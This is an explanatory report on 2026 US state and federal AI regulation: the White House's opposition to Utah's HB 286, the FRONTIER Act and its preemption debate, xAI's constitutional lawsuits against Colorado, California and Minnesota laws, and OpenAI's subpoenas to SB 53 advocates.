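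On January 27 a House committee voted 8-0-2 to recommend the bill (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). White House officials then began calling Fiefia to urge him not to move it forward. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one official told him that nothing he did would satisfy them.

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a letter to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, although the bill was still in the House. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda," but gave no legal reason. The letter had no legal force, so the legislature could still have passed the bill.

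In his reply, Fiefia thanked the White House for its engagement, said they "did not fully align on the path forward," and defended transparency and clear guardrails as the basis of any responsible AI policy. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was blunter. A week after the letter, he told a Washington conference that "regulation should be left to the states," according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal.

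HB 286 never received a final vote. House Majority Leader Casey Snider had moved to "circle" it, a Utah procedure that puts a bill on hold without defeating it. BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the House bills that had not passed when the session ended on March 6.

The legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled the bill, or put it on hold, on February 5, a week before the letter, and that the bill never reached the Senate. Press accounts differ. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) put the letter a few days before Snider's motion, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill died in the Senate.

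The letter therefore can't explain why the House first put the bill on hold. The phone calls might, because Axios reported on February 15 that they had been going on for about two weeks. The letter may then have discouraged the leaders from bringing the bill back. Fiefia blamed the White House, and Schultz's answer suggests that its opposition mattered to him. The bill also had some opposition within Utah. State Senator Daniel McCay welcomed its failure and told Broadband Breakfast, in *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations."

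Fiefia challenged McCay in the Republican primary and beat him. At a panel in Washington on December 1, he said he would bring the bill back in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment on the Utah letter. That statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's opposition to HB 286, which included child-protection plans. The White House may have objected only to the bill's rules on frontier models, but it could have asked Fiefia to remove those.

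Similar bills stalled elsewhere. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, Brad Carson of Public First expected Republican legislators to keep proposing AI rules but wondered whether the people who control the "choke points" would "get intimidated." In Utah, those people were the legislative leaders. Fiefia could introduce a bill and win a committee vote, but he couldn't make the House take it up.

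The pressure had less effect nationally. By June 2026, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois was then completing its own frontier safety law.

### From the White House framework to a bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations to Congress that the executive order had called for. The four-page framework proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" and included principles on protecting children and on shielding consumers from the electricity costs of data centers. It did not change anyone's legal duties, because Congress would first have to enact it.

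Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, welcomed the framework as a roadmap and was promoting a much longer bill of her own. Skrmetti also thought it improved on the moratorium. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told NPR that a federal standard would be better than fifty state ones, but that this proposal "does not earn the right to replace the good work states are doing." EPIC said it offered little protection.

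Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had meanwhile spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LawAI, a legal research institute, reported that she was swayed by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

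The draft would have barred states from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also have created federal requirements, including ones on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption clause could displace the frontier laws of all three states that had them. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House was also a possible obstacle, because it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

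The sponsors introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Neither a discussion draft nor a pending bill has legal force.

If it became law, the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.

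In return, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the people who use or deploy AI, protect minors, and apply general laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though the word "new" might seem to spare laws already on the books. If Congress passed that wording, courts would probably have to decide whether it blocked those laws.

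### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a company offering the same model across the country should not have to follow fifty different laws. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave states where compliance costs too much.

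These are real problems, but they apply less to the frontier safety laws than to state AI regulation in general. Schruers's example comes from a different kind of law, and SB 53's heaviest duties don't apply to most startups. The frontier laws are also similar to one another. Their deadlines for reporting a safety incident differ, but a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest one. The differences could grow as more states legislate, and Illinois already requires audits that California does not.

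A stronger argument for federal rules is that one large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Developers usually sell the same model nationwide, so if California makes them change how they test it, the change also affects Texans, who elected none of the legislators who voted for it. Fiefia partly accepts this argument. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

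Competition with China is another argument against state AI laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork" of state laws. Trump's order also presents state regulation as a threat in a race with foreign adversaries, but it does not estimate how much the state laws slow developers down. The safety laws may slow them only a little, given that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the one in Illinois. A larger number of stricter laws could slow them more.

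State officials mostly answer that Congress has not acted. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she would like a strong federal law and agrees that a patchwork of state laws is undesirable, but she wants states to keep their power to legislate until that law exists. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who has sponsored a bill on chatbot safety, said she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because "it just takes too long." Fifty Republican state lawmakers signed a letter to the White House about its pressure on state AI bills. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios that he would ask for the administration's views on his bill only after he had finished writing it.

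Governors can want a federal AI law and still oppose preemption of state laws. In September 2026, Utah Governor Cox joined other governors in asking Congress for national rules, including whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). At the time, Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" and saying that the only safeguard the country needed was a "high IQ" president. State officials therefore had little reason to give up their own laws in exchange for federal ones he might never sign.

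### Preemption after the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so they would write any federal law from then on. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that instead calls for "floor preemption," under which federal rules would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving in place those that protect people more. If Congress adopted that version, California could keep any part of SB 53 that went further than the federal act. Butler supports a similar approach, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law.

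A floor would give the industry much less of what it wants. Schruers told the panel that the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach." Under a floor, companies would still have to follow every stricter state law, and they might have to argue in court over which laws counted as stricter. Fiefia, by contrast, criticized the FRONTIER Act for blocking states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." Trahan's July summary mentions no time limit on the bar, which would make it even longer.

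Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the veto as a chance for a compromise on lighter rules. If the two sides failed to agree, the state laws would stay in force unless a state repealed its own law or a court blocked it.

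## Can a company stop a state AI law in court?

A company can ask a federal court to block a state AI law before the state has enforced it against anyone. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota between December 2025 and July 2026. Judges refused to block the California and Minnesota laws. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and its legislature replaced the law before any judge had ruled on it.

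### How a challenge before enforcement works

The company usually sues the state's attorney general. The Constitution generally prevents private parties from suing a state itself in federal court, but in *Ex parte Young* (1908) the Supreme Court let them sue to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. Legislators don't enforce the laws they pass, so an order against them wouldn't stop enforcement, and legislative immunity protects them from such suits. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, because the state's AI law gave him alone the power to enforce it.

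A company can sue without first breaking the law, but it must show a credible threat that officials will enforce the law against something it does or plans to do. xAI argued that its customers use Grok to help make decisions about jobs, loans and medical care, so Colorado's law would apply to xAI from the day the law took effect, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

A full case can take years, so the company normally asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law in the meantime. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It must also show that this harm outweighs the harm to the state and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, which gives companies a reason to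 bring First Amendment claims.

A judge can deny a company an injunction without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of intimate body parts that weren't in the original picture. The state said it had tailored the ban narrowly to nonconsensual sexual imagery, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm but didn't decide whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed the same day.

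A lawsuit can also lead a state to change its law without any ruling. The state has to pay for its defense and, if it loses, usually the challenger's legal fees. If the legislature repeals or rewrites the law, the case may become moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that challengers who had won only a preliminary injunction could not collect fees after the state repealed the law. A state that doubts its law will survive in court can therefore save money by changing it early. The attorney general can meanwhile agree not to enforce the law, and is more likely to do so if he never supported it.

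### The constitutional arguments

xAI's complaint against Colorado has six counts: two on speech, two on interstate commerce, and one each on vagueness and equal protection. They concern SB 24-205, Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination." Weiser has not had to answer them, because the court suspended the deadlines. But earlier decisions and the wording of the law suggest how a state would reply.

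On speech, xAI argued that choosing training data and shaping a model's answers are expressive decisions, like designing a video game. It said the law would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that regulate speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass that test. Colorado could answer that it was regulating hiring and lending, and that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory rejection by calling the software's advice speech. That answer is stronger against an employer than against xAI, whose product mostly generates text.

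xAI also objected to the law's disclosure rules, which required developers to report how they assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination. States defending such rules often rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require factual, uncontroversial information in a lawyer's advertising. xAI replied that its reports wouldn't be advertising and that people disagree deeply about what counts as discrimination. Colorado could test the models itself, it added, and publish the results. A federal appeals court accepted a similar First Amendment argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech.

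The commerce claims rest on the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over interstate trade, which courts also read as a limit on the states. Colorado's law covered decisions about Colorado residents even when those residents were out of state. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, gave the example of an out-of-state clinic using Grok to treat a visiting Coloradan. The company said it would have to change Grok nationwide to comply, and that the cost would far exceed any benefit to Colorado.

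Colorado's best answer would be *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. The Court left room to challenge laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, and xAI tried to fit that exception with its clinic example. But xAI also said it had business customers and many registered users in Colorado, which makes it harder to argue that the state has no connection to its business.

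A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It also objected to the requirement of "reasonable care," although courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases. The state could clarify other terms through regulations, but xAI saw a danger in that too, because the attorney general would both define the terms and decide whom to punish.

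xAI's equal protection claim focused on an exemption from SB 24-205's definition of discrimination for AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI said that the law therefore approved some racial preferences while punishing others. It relied on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-conscious college admissions. Colorado could reply that encouraging more people to apply is different from choosing among them by race. It could add that the law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, though xAI read the definition as covering mere statistical imbalances.

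### The agreed pause in xAI v. Weiser

xAI filed its complaint on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect on June 30. The officials responsible for the law had already criticized it. Governor Jared Polis had signed it "with reservations," and Weiser had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. In June 2024, a few weeks after the signing, both had joined the bill author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, in promising to revise it. xAI quoted their statements against the state.

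The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and Weiser did not object. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the request the same day. He had to, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join an equal protection case if the U.S. attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), joining the case was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation.

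The federal government made two equal protection arguments in its complaint, which Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) summarized in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It argued that the law compelled discrimination, because companies would adjust their systems to even out results between demographic groups, and that the law's diversity exemption authorized discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's civil rights work, accused Colorado of forcing companies to "advance a radical, far left worldview."

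The argument about compelled discrimination is awkward for the federal government because Congress has made employers liable for some practices that disadvantage one group, even without any intent to discriminate. If a duty to avoid such effects were unconstitutional because companies might overcorrect, part of federal employment law could be challenged on the same ground.

Also on April 24, the parties jointly asked the court to suspend the case and pause enforcement, noting that legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28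 days after the state adopts final regulations. The pause also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

The pause came by agreement, and the court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. Chung's reasons were that xAI did not oppose it, that it would save the parties the cost of litigation, and that it served the public interest. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) correctly reported that Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law. But some accounts treated the pause as a court victory. In an essay for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Andy Jung wrote that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force "won its first legal challenge" and that the court had "fully blocked enforcement."

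Jung was right that enforcement had stopped. The agreement gave xAI most of what an injunction would have, and xAI didn't have to prove any of its claims. Even if xAI eventually loses, the attorney general can't penalize violations that took place during the pause. The order's wording isn't limited to xAI, so other companies seem to benefit as well, although Cooper and colleagues described the agreement as one not to enforce the law against xAI.

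The case is harder for the federal government to repeat. The Civil Rights Act let it join only because xAI had already sued and had made an equal protection claim. Jung noted that the Justice Department would face greater challenges in cases it brought itself, and that each lawsuit can deal with only one law.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado repealed and replaced SB 24-205 on May 14, 2026, about two and a half weeks after the pause began. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the new law, SB 26-189.

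The lawsuit probably did not cause the change by itself. A working group that Polis convened in October 2025 had published a proposed replacement on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued. State Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg Government in April that leaving such a complicated bill to the end of the session was "par for the course." She expected a rewrite to pass before June 30. The federal intervention may still have helped the legislators who wanted a weaker law, but the pause meant the old rules would no longer take effect if legislators failed to agree.

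Jung described the replacement as narrower than the 2024 law. The March proposal shows which duties the governor wanted to remove, but legislators were still negotiating the wording two weeks before the session ended.

| Subject | The 2024 law, SB 24-205 | The governor's March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care | Removed the duty to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination |
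| Internal checks | Companies using high-risk systems needed a risk-management program and impact assessments | Dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk |
| Developers' disclosures | Reports on discrimination risks to customers, the public and the attorney general | Narrower disclosures |
| Notice to individuals | Companies had to tell people when a system helped decide their case | Kept transparency notices as the main requirement |
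| Responsibility for a discriminatory result | The attorney general could penalize violations of the law's own duties | The developer was liable if a customer used the tool as designed, and the customer if it changed or misused the tool |

The proposal would have removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the duty that xAI attacked most heavily. But a developer would still have been liable if an employer used its hiring tool exactly as the developer intended and the results were discriminatory. Titone expected the final bill to set out who was responsible under Colorado's existing civil rights law.

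Enforcement may not begin when the new act takes effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser had scheduled a hearing on the proposed regulations for October 26 and that enforcement was still on hold. By November 16, xAI had not requested a preliminary injunction, since its 28 days to do so start only when the regulations are final. The court must then hear from both sides and rule, so companies may have duties under the act for months before anyone can penalize them for violations.

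Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that federal officials kept using the old law as an example after its repeal.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of the data used to build them. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company said its datasets were valuable because they were secret, and called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Simpson (2026) recounted in *xAI v. Bonta*. It also argued that California was compelling it to speak.

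The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. LawAI explained that the outcome depends on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 also covers models released before the law passed, which could help xAI. But the law expressly requires only summaries, not a searchable list of individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI therefore has to show that even a general description would give away something valuable.

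On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction because it had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*. The ruling left the law in force while the case continued, and xAI could still win, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the ruling when it calls it the first federal one to uphold a state AI transparency law.

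xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California told the court that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That wording suggests that the state wanted a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, which demands a compelling interest. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that this free-speech organization filed in July, arguing that the public needs more information about generative AI. The court heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

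### What a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would involve

None of xAI's three lawsuits challenges SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Several of the arguments against Colorado's law would be weak against these two. Neither deals with racial preferences, and SB 53 defines its central term, catastrophic risk, with numbers, which makes the term harder to call vague.

The compelled-speech argument fits both laws much better, because they require developers to publish information. Simpson warned that *xAI v. Bonta* could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens many kinds of transparency laws nationwide. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York, though judges there could still find it persuasive.

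In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But it temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. An SB 53 incident report resembles the emissions reports the court allowed, since both describe something that has happened. A framework for managing catastrophic risk involves more prediction and judgment, so it could be easier to challenge. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and withhold trade secrets from the published version.

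### When a lawsuit reaches legislators

Courts can decide most of these claims without anyone reading legislators' emails. A judge decides whether a law is vague by examining its wording, and can decide whether it burdens interstate commerce by looking at its effects on companies. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to let the alleged aims of some members of Congress invalidate a law against burning draft cards, because it considered guessing at legislators' motives hazardous.

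This changes when a claim depends on why the legislature acted. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court described evidence that can help prove officials adopted a neutral-looking policy for a racially discriminatory purpose, including the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. A challenger might find some of this evidence in early drafts or in messages between a bill author and an outside drafter. A challenger claiming that a state wrote its law to protect local companies from outside competitors would have a similar reason to look there.

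xAI's equal protection claim against Colorado comes close to this. The company complained that SB 24-205 contained no statement of purpose and no findings about discrimination by AI systems. It argued that Colorado would have to identify the discrimination it was trying to remedy and produce strong evidence of it. In *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996), which xAI cited, the Supreme Court required a state defending a racial classification to show that its claimed goal was the legislature's actual purpose. If Colorado said that the diversity exemption was meant to correct past discrimination, xAI could ask for evidence that legislators had that goal when they wrote it. It might then send non-party subpoenas to Rodriguez, his aides or groups that worked on the bill, though they could object, and the legislators could claim legislative privilege.

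The agreed pause suspended the Colorado case before discovery. A bill author can reduce the risk by putting the reasons for a bill, and the evidence for them, in the text or the public committee record. The state can then defend the law without using private files. But a challenger who alleges that the published reasons are a pretext will still want to compare them with the emails.

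## What did OpenAI's subpoenas to bill advocates demand, and what came of them?

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. It demanded, among other things, all their documents and communications about the bill. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk that wasn't about SB 53. Encode refused to hand anything over, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have asked a court to compel Encode to comply.

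### The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing Altman and a top deputy of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI was then trying to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary stakes in its business.

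OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, harassing legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets," the $97.4 billion offer he and his partners had made that February (OpenAI, 2025). A federal judge let the counterclaims go ahead in August, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

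The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to question outsiders. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the nonprofits' records might help prove harassment. Even Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, wrote in posts that thezvi reproduced that OpenAI had a right to relevant information from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded.

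OpenAI had suspected for months that its opponents had an undisclosed backer. Before legislators amended it, a California bill, AB 501, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The little-known Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity backed the bill. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, suggested that the coalition was echoing arguments Musk had made in court. The coalition denied that Musk financed it.

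### Who received subpoenas

By October 20, 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI subpoenaed them. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists The Midas Project, Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the coalition behind AB 501, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. Some of their staff also received personal subpoenas.

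*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served Encode and Calvin separately in early August. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin saw the visit as part of an attempt to intimidate him. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said that the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. This would explain why a deputy came, but Calvin told Field that the visit had surprised him.

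Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On August 19, his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston was traveling in California, so he received OpenAI's two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the organization. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also received a subpoena that month, and the institute received its own on October 2.

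Only some of these recipients had anything to do with the lawsuit. Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which someone outside a case gives the court a view on a legal question. The brief supported Musk's argument that the restructuring would harm the public interest. According to Page, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one. Like Encode, those three had taken part in public campaigns against the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation had led a petition asking California's attorney general to stop it.

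Several of the groups were also unlikely allies for Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Ekō, a consumer watchdog, had run a Times Square billboard attacking Musk and had told OpenAI before the subpoena that it got more than 70% of its money from small online donations. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with him. OpenAI didn't have to take either group's word, but a short request about money from Musk would have been enough to check.

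### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the list of requests and invited people to judge what it was "really focused on." In the list, "Musk" also covers his companies and associates.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk or his bid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on any part that Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg played in Encode's advocacy or lobbying about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
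| 3 | Encode's communications with those same people and organizations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
| 4 | Documents on any actual or possible donation from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | Records showing every source of Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any on Musk's involvement | No |
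| 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets | Mostly |

Most of the list fits OpenAI's theory that Musk was using nonprofits against it. Zuckerberg and Meta appear because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, $10 million in 2015. Even thezvi, who called the subpoenas "paranoid lawfare," found no fault with the request about Musk's donations.

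Requests 5, 6 and 7 had no such limit. Request 5 would have required Encode to name every donor, including people who had never met Musk. Request 6 covered anything Encode's staff had written about OpenAI's structure, which would include their messages to the officials deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

Request 7 mentioned Musk only after the word "including," so his involvement was one example of what OpenAI wanted. The request would also have covered an email between Encode and Senator Wiener's aides about reporting deadlines, or Encode's notes on which amendments it could accept, even if neither had anything to do with Musk. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request didn't list those groups, but it covered anything they had discussed with him about the bill.

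Neel Nanda, a researcher at the rival company Google DeepMind, raised the possibility that people inside OpenAI had talked to Encode about SB 53, which protects employees of AI companies who report dangers. If Encode had complied with the subpoena, OpenAI could have learned which of its current and former employees were helping a group that wanted to regulate it.

OpenAI was also trying to change the bill. In its August letter to Newsom, it sought an exemption for companies that had federal safety agreements or had joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Encode was on the other side of that negotiation, and The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* credits it with helping to draft SB 53. OpenAI would have learned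 from Encode's files where the bill's supporters were willing to compromise, unless the court had restricted the documents to OpenAI's trial lawyers.

### Requests about two other bills

OpenAI asked Encode about legislation, and Field reported that it also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for all documents and communications about SB 1047 and AB 501.

The AB 501 request had a much clearer link to the lawsuit. That bill was about OpenAI's restructuring, which Musk was fighting in court, so evidence that he had secretly organized it could have supported the harassment claim. SB 1047 had no provision on the company's structure, and Newsom had vetoed it almost a year earlier. Musk had endorsed SB 1047 publicly, so OpenAI didn't need a nonprofit's files to prove his support.

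Johnston's subpoena demanded that The Midas Project disclose all its funding sources and hand over its documents on OpenAI's governance, structure and possible investors. It mentioned no bill, as Kwon pointed out when he posted it. Johnston said the demands amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. His group had published *The OpenAI Files*, a report that drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

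### OpenAI's explanation

Calvin went public on October 10, 2025, eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53. He told Goldman he had waited because he didn't want the bill to become a story about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Kwon replied the same day and again later.

Kwon argued that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. He said Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd for a safety organization to take Musk's side, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI. He wrote that anyone who joins a lawsuit becomes subject to standard legal processes. He argued that a subpoena is a routine way to gather facts and doesn't accuse the recipient of anything, and that Encode could have said so if it had nothing relevant.

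He also denied that the subpoenas targeted SB 53, repeating that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. He said a request for "all" documents was "standard language" that lawyers on each side expect to negotiate down, and that critics had focused on one word and ignored the hundreds of others that showed OpenAI was interested in Musk. He added that several groups that had filed nothing in the case had campaigned in support of Musk's position, some of them "suddenly newly formed," and that this raised the same questions about funding and coordination.

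In September, O'Leary said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, according to The Decoder.

Ray Seilie, a litigator who commented on the dispute for NBC News, said that OpenAI's decision to ask Calvin only for documents suggested it was sincerely looking for a connection with Musk, even if it was wrong to suspect one. If the company had wanted to harass Calvin, he argued, it could have made him answer its lawyers' questions under oath for a full day.

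### How well the explanation fits the requests

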